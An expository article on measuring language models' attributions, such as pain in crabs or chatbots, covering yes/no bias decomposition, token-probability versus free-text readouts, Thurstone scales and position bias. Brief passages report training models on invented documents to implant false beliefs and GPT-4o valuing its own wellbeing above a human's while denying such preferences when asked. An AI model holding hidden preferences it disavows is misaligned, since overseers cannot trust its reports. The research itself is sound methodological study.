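# Measuring what language models attribute to entities: forced choices, yes/no questions and the control of response bias

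## What a model's answer about an entity measures

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train the best-known ones to hold a conversation, so researchers can ask them which things have minds, for example whether a dog, a crab, a chatbot or a stone can feel pain. Several research groups have collected such answers and interpreted them as the model's view of who can suffer and who matters morally, but the answers also depend on how the question is presented.

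Suppose a researcher asks a model "Can a crab feel pain?" and it answers yes. In a new conversation, it also answers yes to "Is a crab unable to feel pain?" Asked "Which can feel more pain, a crab or a chatbot?", it picks the crab. This example is invented, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten current models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and found that their answers to mirrored questions were often inconsistent. A researcher who asked only one of the two yes/no questions would report that the model attributes pain to crabs or denies that they feel it, depending on the question. The comparison does not settle the matter, because even a respondent who thinks crabs feel almost nothing should pick the crab.

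An attribution is a property, such as pain, that a model's answers assign to an entity. A probe is a question with a fixed answer format that a researcher uses to measure an attribution. The model's answer combines a stance, which depends on the content of the question and persists when its form changes, with response bias, which depends on the form regardless of content.

Huang separates the two with some arithmetic on a flip pair, meaning two versions of one question that differ in a single irrelevant feature. For the crab, let p₊ be the share of pain-affirming answers when "yes" affirms pain ("Can a crab feel pain?"), and p₋ the share when "no" affirms it ("Is a crab unable to feel pain?"). Then

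z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the stance and b the pull toward "yes", each on a scale from −1 to +1. With invented numbers: if the model answers "yes" to the first question 80% of the time and "yes" to the second 40% of the time, then p₊ is 0.8, p₋ is 0.6, z is 0.4 and b is 0.2. A model whose answer was always "yes" would score zero for stance and 1 for bias, which is what one would want. The method does assume that the two questions are true opposites. And if the prompt always prints "Yes" before "No", b cannot tell a pull toward the word from a pull toward whatever comes first.

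### Why a stance is not yet a belief

A stance that survives every rewording is still only a regularity in the answers to one question. Whether it counts as a belief depends on how belief is defined. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that claim or text that agrees with it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, likewise looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. A well-measured stance comes close to meeting this standard of consistency by construction.

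Other writers require more than a model's answers before attributing beliefs to it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes what a model knows from what people can come to know by using it. People can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France, much as they could from an atlas, but this doesn't show whether the model has an internal state of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the network and propose four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where the truth is known (accuracy), stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning (coherence), take the same form across subjects (uniformity), and be used by the model when producing text (use). They test accuracy only on settled facts and leave out contested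 claims such as whether humans have free will. Whether a dog or a stone feels pain might count as settled, but whether a crab or a chatbot does hardly can, so representations of pain in crabs and chatbots have to be judged by the other three standards.

A direct question also cannot show whether a model uses a claim in other tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model, Llama 3.3 70B, on documents written around false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment budget, and checked whether the false temperature affected the result. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Plausible false claims mostly held up in these tests. But a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve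 physics problems, then correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single question about gravity would have shown only one of these behaviours. An equivalent test for crabs would be to ask for cooking instructions, or for handling rules on a fishing boat, without mentioning pain, and check whether the answer includes any precautions against it.

A model's answers can also leave out information that the network represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal states, and in every model they distinguished true statements from false ones, including negated statements, at or near ceiling. Before post-training, several of the models gave answers that did not use this information, and post-training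 corrected this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. A stance on crab pain therefore describes the model's output, not necessarily what the network represents.

### How an answer becomes a number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens; at zero, the program always picks the most likely one. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer.

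When asked "Can a crab feel pain? Answer yes or no", a model without reasoning might assign a probability of 0.66 to "Yes", 0.22 to "No" and 0.08 to "The", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are again invented). A readout is a method for turning these probabilities into a measurement, and three are in common use.

The method that takes the least compute uses the first-token probabilities directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks models yes/no questions about animals and rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, which for the crab gives 0.66 / 0.88 = 0.75. This needs only one call to the model and has no sampling noise. But rescaling discards the probability of all tokens other than "Yes" and "No", and if that probability is large, the ratio describes an answer the model would seldom write. To guard against this, *Prompt framing governs LLM default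 following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of all valid answers among the top five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, it excludes the case from any analysis that needs the full distribution. The crab example, with a total of 0.88, would be excluded from those analyses.

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With the probabilities above, about 66 answers in 100 would begin with "Yes", 22 with "No" and 12 with something else that a person or a program has to read. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats token probabilities as a good approximation to these frequencies, provided that the token is the answer. Many researchers also restrict the output so that only a valid option can appear. Sampling does not require access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.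 *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could obtain the twenty most likely tokens from GPT-4o but none from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, lists Gemini models from version 2.0 on among those that return token probabilities, so access depends on the provider and the date.

The third readout lets the model answer in its own words and has a classifier, often another language model, sort the text into "can feel pain", "cannot" or "no clear answer". It takes the most computation, and the classifier can make its own mistakes. But it is the only one of the three that allows a refusal or an "it depends" without special provision. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports all these methods.

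### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The choice of readout matters because readouts don't always agree. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by token probability made sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. This method is less suitable for chat models, which may open with "Sure" or decline to answer.

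*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 opinion questions from public surveys. It showed each question ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the likeliest option letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained much of the mismatch (the 7B model declined up to half of the questions), but a considerable share remained when refusals were excluded. The first token was also easy to influence. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70B model's likeliest first-token option was "C" about 85% of the time.

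Those models are old, so the 66% should not be applied to current ones, but the same mechanism still affects newer chat models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the readout can fail in them. The most likely first token may not be an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may be a valid letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The paper's remedy is to begin the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points, so the old readout had badly underestimated some models' accuracy.

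A fixed opening helps less with questions of opinion. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how people with given backgrounds had answered political surveys. They also ran two of the models with reasoning switched on. They presented the answer options in four ways, as full text or behind letters, each in original or reversed order. They measured agreement across the four with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

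| Readout | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Token after a fixed opening | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Written choice, valid options only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The comparison with real voters in the same study is weak evidence of a model's own stance, because predicting a voter is a different task from stating whether a crab feels pain. The agreement figures are more relevant, since they don't require a correct answer. In the larger models, the written answers were mostly stable when the layout changed, but the token probabilities mostly were not.

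A reasoning model's output begins with its reasoning, so Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning ends. Even there, token-based methods were especially prone to invalid answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* instead asks its reasoning models to state a probability in words, which changes both the question and how the answer is measured. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses a more careful version of the token method, in which the model writes a structured answer and the probabilities are taken at the position of the stance word. "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token has to be multiplied by the probability of the next one.

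There is less evidence on the newest models, and it is mixed. *AgentHabit* (2026) scored how likely four recent open models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, were to continue a question with each of several written descriptions of a habit. The most probable description matched the models' own multiple-choice answers only 33.7% of the time, and their behaviour on everyday tasks 28.3% of the time. The models were not shown the descriptions as options, so this does not test the first-token method itself, but it is a reason not to assume that any probability readout gives the model's answer. (The multiple-choice answers matched behaviour in 45.7% of cases, which is relevant to the difference between stance and belief.) Huang, however, had frontier models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in free text, used a second model to sort the texts, and found a median correlation of 0.87 with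 the same models' graded ratings. The correlation was just as high with yes/no answers after he balanced their form. Written answers from current models can therefore yield a fairly stable stance, at least on those dilemmas. For a question about crabs, it seems safest to read the written answer and to use token probabilities only after checking them against it.

### What survey researchers already knew

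These problems are familiar to people who design questionnaires. Kalton and Schuman's *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982) already reviewed a substantial literature on wording, the order of alternatives and how to treat "don't know". Order effects in humans have no fixed direction. Holbrook et al. (2007) note that on questions with two options, such as whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem, some studies find an advantage for the first option, others for the last, and others no effect.

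Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, put the effect at about 10%, according to Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Acquiescence differs from a preference for the word "yes". Asked "Do you disagree that a crab can feel pain?", a respondent who goes along with the statement about crabs answers "no", while one who prefers the word "yes" answers "yes". Braun put questions of this kind to models about legal texts and found that their English answers drifted toward "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Researchers can therefore use human findings to decide which features of a question to vary, but not to predict which way a model's answers will move.

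Three basic designs put this into practice. A forced choice names two or more entities, such as a crab and a chatbot, asks which can feel more pain, and accepts only one of them as the answer. A yes/no question asks whether a single entity has the property, ideally in both a positive and a negative version. Presentation in both orders runs the same comparison twice, once with the crab first and once with the chatbot first, so that any advantage from position goes to each equally often.

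## Forced-choice comparisons and the scales fitted to them

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked visitors to a website to compare the minds of 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a five-year-old girl, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Researchers who study language models with forced choices use much the same method.

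Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as pain, fear or planning, or one of six personal judgments, such as which character to save from destruction. Each respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters. The pain survey asked which character was more capable of "experiencing physical or emotional pain". Respondents answered on a five-point scale that ran from "Much more this one" under one picture to the same words under the other, with "Both equally" in the middle. This was not strictly a forced choice, because a respondent who thought that neither the dead woman nor the robot could feel anything could mark them as equal.

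Each character appeared in 12 of the 78 comparisons, and its pain score was its average rating across those comparisons and all respondents to the pain survey. The 2,399 completed surveys gave a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. Gray and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why some columns of a table rise and fall together. They found two dimensions. Experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency, which covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others, accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

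Experience also correlated with how painful respondents would find it to harm a character (r = 0.85), and agency with how much the character would deserve punishment for causing a death (r = 0.82). A comparison therefore has to specify which attribute is being compared. If asked "Which has more of a mind, a crab or a chatbot?", respondents could give either answer, depending on whether they think of feeling or of planning.

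### From single choices to a scale

To run such a comparison on a language model, a researcher first describes the entities and the attribute. Small differences between the descriptions can affect the result. Gray and colleagues introduced the dog as Charlie, "a beloved member of the Graham family", and the frog by its size, colour and habitat, which may have favoured the dog. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) kept the length, structure and phrasing of the descriptions constant when they had people rate 26 entities in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. The attribute needs the same care, because a phrase like "physical or emotional pain" joins two capacities, and a respondent might place a crab differently on each.

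The usual prompt comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known application of the method to language models. It presents two states of the world as Option A and Option B, with instructions to choose the preferred one and respond with only "A" or "B". The paper is about preferences, but the procedure works for any attribute that comes in degrees. For pain, the question could be "Which can feel more pain?", with "a crab" and "a chatbot" as the options.

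Next the researcher collects choices. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used this template to study what GPT-5.1 prefers in teaching. He asked about each pair ten times, five times in each order, and used the share of choices that went to an option as its probability of winning. A dog, a crab, a chatbot and a stone make six pairs, so comparing them this way takes 60 calls. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also varied the wording of the prompt and gave the items random identifiers, so that a bias toward one label would not always favour the same item.

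The last step turns the six probabilities into one number per entity. Mazeika and colleagues use a model that Autenrieth traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. It assumes that an entity has no fixed value. Each time the entity comes up, its value is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the entity with the higher draw wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that x beats y is the probability that this difference is above zero:

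P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

"x ≻ y" means the respondent chooses x over y, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below t. Suppose the dog has a mean of 1, the crab a mean of 0, and both a variance of 1. The difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick the dog in about 76 conversations out of 100. If its answers about crabs were much less settled, with a variance of 7, the same difference in means would give about 64 out of 100.

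The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each entity a single score s and has no separate variances:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sx − sy))

A difference of 1 now gives 0.73, and it takes a difference of about 1.15 to give 0.76. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them mostly affects the units. Researchers can also add a term for printed order to Bradley-Terry.

Software fits either model by adjusting the numbers until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares. A common measure of the mismatch for a pair is −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)], where t is the observed share and p is the prediction. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), which trains a model to rank unfinished solutions to reasoning problems, uses this formula with Bradley-Terry and enters a tie as t = 0.5. A language model that answers "A" in both orders also produces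 t = 0.5 when the researcher averages the orders, and Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as a sign of indifference.

Continuing with invented numbers, let the chatbot have a mean of −1.3 and the stone −1.7, with all variances at 1. The Thurstone model then predicts how often the entity on the left wins:

| | against the crab | against the chatbot | against the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
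| Dog | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Crab | | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot | | | 0.61 |

With the variances fixed, these six probabilities depend on only three differences between means, so the scale may not fit a model's answers. If the model picked the dog over the crab, the crab over the stone and the stone over the dog, each nine times in ten, no set of means would reproduce all three results.

Distances on such a scale measure how reliably the model tells two entities apart, not how much more pain it attributes to one than the other. The dog is 1 above the crab because the model picks the crab about a quarter of the time. A model that consistently attributed very slightly more pain to dogs than to crabs would pick the dog every time, and the fit would put them far apart. Completely consistent answers therefore give an order but very little information about distance. If the dog won every comparison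 with every other entity, the fit could raise its mean without limit, and the printed number would depend on when the software stopped or how it penalised large values.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entities. Autenrieth asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, which took 102,960 calls to GPT-5.1. The 500 items in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, so a full survey of one model with ten samples per pair would take more than 1.2 million calls.

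Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of the pairs and use the early answers to choose the rest. They begin with a random set of pairs in which every item appears equally often, collect the model's choices and fit a first Thurstone scale. From the unused pairs, they then pick those whose items have similar means on that scale and have appeared in few comparisons. If too few pairs meet both conditions, they relax the cut-offs and, if necessary, fill the batch with random pairs. They query the new batch, refit the scale and repeat. For the same number of queries, the resulting scale predicted choices more accurately than one fitted to randomly picked pairs.

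For example, after a first round with the four entities, the model would almost certainly choose the dog over the stone again, so the researcher would learn little from repeating that comparison. The chatbot and the stone are close enough that their order is still in doubt. With four entities, the researcher may as well ask about every pair, but a list of a hundred animals and machines has 4,950 pairs.

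The paper also describes an optional last step that uses the fitted scale to fill in answers for unasked pairs when its predictions are confident enough. These answers shouldn't count as evidence that the scale fits, because they come from the scale itself.

### What "Utility Engineering" found

The 500 items, called "outcomes" in the paper, were short descriptions of possible events. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak."), and others concerned the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The number of models is given as 23 in the main text (18 open and 5 proprietary), but the appendix lists 33. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

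The first test was for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fitted scales also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. When models could answer in free text to questions such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

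The paper is best known for its "exchange rates". Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare quantities, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where U is the fitted value, N the quantity, and a and b are constants for that good. Two quantities are worth the same when their curves reach the same height. If both countries have the same slope a, the ratio of lives at which this happens is e^((b_Y − b_X)/a). By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the paper notes, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

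Because the formula contains an exponential, small shifts on the scale produce large ratios. With an invented slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the two curves gives a ratio of ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one. The fitted values run from roughly −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.6 is not large. The prompt also let the model rate two lives as equal only by answering inconsistently.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the scales stay similar when the form of the questions changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". They also placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. In each case, the fitted means correlated highly across versions. Changing the temperature also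 made little difference (r above 0.99), though GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to the number of samples.

These checks support the overall ranking, but they cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A correlation across a wide range of outcomes also depends mostly on the large differences. If a list includes both an asteroid impact and a fall in poverty, its rankings under almost any two wordings will correlate well, even if neighbouring items swap places. The exchange rates depend on differences between similar items, where a high overall correlation is least informative.

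The study's five proprietary models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2) all have successors several generations newer, and its open models have successors too. Later work has mostly confirmed that models' choices are coherent. Autenrieth found that 99.78% of GPT-5.1's sampled triples contained no cycles, and the fitted scale matched 92.79% of its choices between pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 scales, each fitted to one model's choices in one domain of outcomes, predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. Neither result concerns how models value American and Japanese lives, so the exchange rates are best read as findings about GPT-4o.

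### Why the scale has no zero

In both formulas, the means affect the prediction only through their difference, so adding the same number to every mean does not change any probability. If we add 2 to every mean on the invented scale, the dog moves to 3, the crab to 2, the chatbot to 0.7 and the stone to 0.3. Every entity now has a positive score, although the model's choices are the same. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor does not change the predictions.

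The main limit of forced choices for measuring attributions is that they don't show whether the model attributes pain to either entity. The model picks the chatbot over the stone in 61% of comparisons, which is consistent with attributing pain to both, to the chatbot alone, or to neither. A model that denies pain to both must still choose one of the two options. It may favour the chatbot because chatbots talk about pain, or because "chatbot" seems a more sensible answer to a question about feelings. More samples would make the 61% estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide between these readings.

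Gray and colleagues had the same problem with human respondents. For their chart, they rescaled the scores on each dimension to run from 0 to 1. A character at the bottom of the experience scale was judged to have less experience than the others in the survey, but the chart doesn't show whether respondents thought it had any. Ladak and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for ratings on a scale where zero had a stated meaning. Their 975 American participants judged how much each entity could experience pain and pleasure, from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and gave ChatGPT about the same rating as a rock.

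Exchange rates between lives don't require the fitted values to have a zero, because adding a constant raises both curves equally and they still cross at the same quantities. The number of lives does have a natural zero. One could compare numbers of dogs and crabs in pain in the same way, but this would give a relative weight and would presuppose that the model attributes some pain to both.

### Giving the scale an anchor

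One remedy is to include reference entities whose status is hardly in dispute. If the researcher assumes that a stone feels nothing and sets it to 0, the invented scale becomes dog 2.7, crab 1.7, chatbot 0.4 and stone 0. The zero point is only as good as that assumption, and a single reference item doesn't show how large a gap has to be to mean anything. Adding a chair, a thermostat and a dead crab would be better. A model that attributes pain to none of these may still rank them in some order, and the spread of their scores shows how far apart the method can place things that all feel nothing. If the chatbot falls within that spread, the fact that it scores higher than the stone is no evidence that the model attributes pain to it.

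A second remedy adds a yes/no question about each entity and looks for the point on the scale where the answers turn from no to yes. Using both the positive and the negative question from the previous section, the share of pain-affirming answers is the average of p₊ and p₋. One can then fit

P(affirm pain in x) = Φ((μx − τ) / s)

where τ is the threshold and s describes how gradually the answers change around it. Suppose the model affirms pain almost always for the dog, 84% of the time for the crab, 12% for the chatbot and 3% for the stone. With the original means, a threshold of −0.6 and an s of 0.6 reproduce these figures. Subtracting the threshold gives dog 1.6, crab 0.6, chatbot −0.7 and stone −1.1, and now the signs carry information, because the model usually affirms pain above zero and usually denies it below. The negative numbers are not amounts of anything, so the chatbot's lead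 over the stone doesn't mean that it feels more. A researcher who asked only the positive question would also risk shifting the threshold, since a pull toward "yes" raises every entity's share at once.

The method assumes that yes/no answers and forced choices reflect the same ordering of entities, which the data can contradict. If a model affirmed pain more often for the chatbot than for the crab but chose the crab in direct comparisons, no threshold would reconcile the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2026), which measures what it calls the functional pleasure and pain of language models, gives some idea of how closely two formats agree. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that the researchers placed pairs of past conversations in a model's context, asked which had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted a Thurstone scale to the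 choices. They also asked the model to rate single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 as neutral. The average correlation between the two measures across 42 models was 0.47, with closer agreement in larger models. At that level of correlation, a threshold from one format could easily misplace entities on a scale from the other.

*AI Wellbeing* also reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04 and attempts to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safety rules) −1.63. The order of these activities comes from the comparisons and does not depend on the zero point, but the signs do. Moving the zero up by 0.2 would make the score for legal and compliance tasks negative. The Center for AI Safety also publishes an index that ranks current models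 by the share of their interactions that are not confidently negative. This ranking depends on the zero point much more than the scale does.

### What a good fit shows

When a single set of means predicts choices left out of the fit, the model's answers are not random and mostly follow one order. Many things besides a preference or a conviction can produce such an order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses the same kind of question to compare the populations of American cities, the half-lives of atoms and the funniness of jokes. A model that can recall city populations should produce a well-fitting scale of cities, even if it has no preference about their size. Similarly, a model that had learned from its training text how animals are usually ranked by sentience could produce an orderly scale of pain, whatever it would answer when asked whether any particular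 animal feels pain.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher includes. Almost any model will rank a dog above a stone, and a list with twenty mammals and twenty kinds of rock would give excellent overall accuracy even if the model guessed when comparing a crab with a chatbot. Accuracy on the close pairs is more useful, particularly when those pairs are the reason for the study.

The evidence on whether a fitted scale predicts other behaviour is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues' results from free-text questions suggest that it does to some degree, though choosing a painting in free text is still close to choosing it from a list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a harder test, in which models wrote competition entries and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's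 own scale, and judges compared the entries. A model that cared about these outcomes might write better for the ones it ranked highly. The paper describes its result as a "utility-behavior gap", even though all its scales had passed the accuracy check. A scale of pain attributions could also pass that check and fail to predict other behaviour.

Distances are also hard to compare between models because a fitted scale spreads out more when a model's choices are more consistent. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use consistency as a test for damage. They fit a Thurstone scale to a model's choices among 500 items, average |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over pairs and multiply by 100, so the result is 0 when every choice is a coin toss and 100 when every choice is certain. Training on invented documents, much as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false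 beliefs, lowered this measure from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama 3.3 70B. The documents were meant to instil particular habits, such as concern for animal welfare, but choices across the whole list became less decisive. If a dog and a stone moved closer together on a pain scale after such training, a researcher would first have to rule out that all the distances had shrunk.

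Some researchers have tested whether a model's internal states support the fitted scale. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the fitted values from these states, more accurately in larger models. *AI Wellbeing* did the same for twelve open models and predicted 82.9% of choices, against 84.6% for the scale fitted directly to the answers. It concludes that the measure is more than an artefact of the output text. Williams accepts that recent studies like these have found internal states that affect behaviour, but argues that the studies don't separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play. This objection matters more for a chatbot's place on a pain scale than for a crab's, because the model is then ranking something like itself and may be playing an assistant that its developers have trained to describe AI systems in a certain way.

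*Multiple latent orderings* argues that several orderings together predict models' choices better than a single one. For pain, a model might rank entities by their nervous systems in some conversations and by how readily people sympathise with them in others. The dog would rank high in both, but a crab would rank above a cartoon dog in the first and below it in the second. A single fitted mean would average the two rankings and could put both the crab and the cartoon dog near the middle, where neither ranking puts them.

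## Position bias and the presentation of each pair in both orders

Position bias is a tendency to choose the option printed in a particular place, and label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as "A", wherever it appears. The usual pairwise prompt doesn't separate the two, because A comes first in both orders. One version lists "Option A: a crab" above "Option B: a chatbot", and the reversed version lists "Option A: a chatbot" above "Option B: a crab". A model that picks the first option in both versions could have either bias.

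Position bias can be strong enough to decide the answer. Much of the evidence comes from LLM judges, which are language models that compare two pieces of text and choose the better one. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a judge had compared the same two texts in both orders. One of its 18 judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose whichever text came first more than 99% of the time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. Telling the model that the order was random did not remove the bias.

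### Separating the place from the letter

Exchanging the letters independently of the order gives four versions of the question. The shares in this table are invented.

| First line | Second line | Share choosing the crab |
|---|---|---|
| A: a crab | B: a chatbot | 0.95 |
| A: a chatbot | B: a crab | 0.27 |
| B: a crab | A: a chatbot | 0.50 |
| B: a chatbot | A: a crab | 0.88 |

The model chooses the crab 73% of the time on average when it comes first and 58% when it comes second, so the effect of place is about 15 points. It chooses the crab 92% of the time when the crab is labeled A and only 38% when it is labeled B, so the effect of the letter is about 53 points. The letter therefore affects this model's choices more than place does. The top two rows, which are the usual flip pair, show only the combined effect of 68 points.

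Three versions would be enough if the effects of position and label were additive. The fourth version is a way to check whether they are, and it seems worth the extra calls because a list with B above A is unusual and a model may react to that too. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, changes one feature at a time, so it presents questions with two options in only the first three versions. For questions with four options, it uses four orders, so that each option takes each position once.

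Researchers disagree about whether option letters or option positions contribute more to this bias. Zheng et al., as summarised by Didenko and colleagues, argue that the letters are the main cause. On 1,000 four-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, at 32.3%. Moving the letters to other positions changed the imbalance little. Removing the letters and scoring the text of each option instead lowered a measure of the imbalance from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

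*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found it inconclusive because the effect varied widely between models. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the bias still changed unpredictably.

An experiment with survey questions may explain some of the disagreement. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomised answer order and letters separately and found that small models favoured "A". It attributed this to "A" being a common first word in English sentences. To test this, it also offered "I" as a label, and the small models then favoured "I". With labels such as "R", "S" and "N", which have similar frequencies in English, label bias fell somewhat, but position bias rose substantially in models of all sizes. A preference for certain letters can apparently mask position bias, so which effect looks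 larger depends on the labels.

More recently, *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose the best of several images and replaced the option letters with meaningless two-character codes. The model still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. This result comes from one model and a task with images, and most of the other evidence comes from questions with more than two options and from models several generations old. None of it establishes how position would affect a current model's answer to a question about crabs and chatbots.

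Neutral labels are therefore no substitute for reversing the order. *ABCD* (2026) tried marking every option with the same symbol, such as a dash or an "X", and suggests that "X" may introduce a bias because people often use it to mark wrong answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* combines its random identifiers with both orders for every pair. A researcher who only wants to estimate a stance doesn't need to know whether the bias comes from the letter or the position, because reversing the usual prompt swaps both, so either bias favors each option once.

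### What the two orders measure

Let p₁ be the probability that the model chooses entity X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability that it chooses X when X comes second. The flip pair gives two numbers:

m = (p₁ + p₂) / 2  and  d = p₁ − p₂

The mean m estimates the stance, and 0.5 means no preference. The difference d measures the bias. It is 0 if the order has no effect, 1 if the model always picks the first option and −1 if it always picks the second. It does not depend on which entity the researcher calls X. In the top two rows of the table, m is 0.61 and d is 0.68. Huang used the same arithmetic for yes/no questions, with z equal to 2m − 1.

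Because neither probability can be below 0 or above 1, the two numbers limit each other:

|2m − 1| + |d| ≤ 1

If the crab's mean is 0.9, for example, d cannot exceed 0.2. A large order effect can therefore occur only in a pair whose averaged stance is weak. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, cite a finding by Shi et al. (2025) that position bias depends on the gap in quality between two texts. Some relationship of this kind would appear even if the underlying pull toward one position were the same for every pair.

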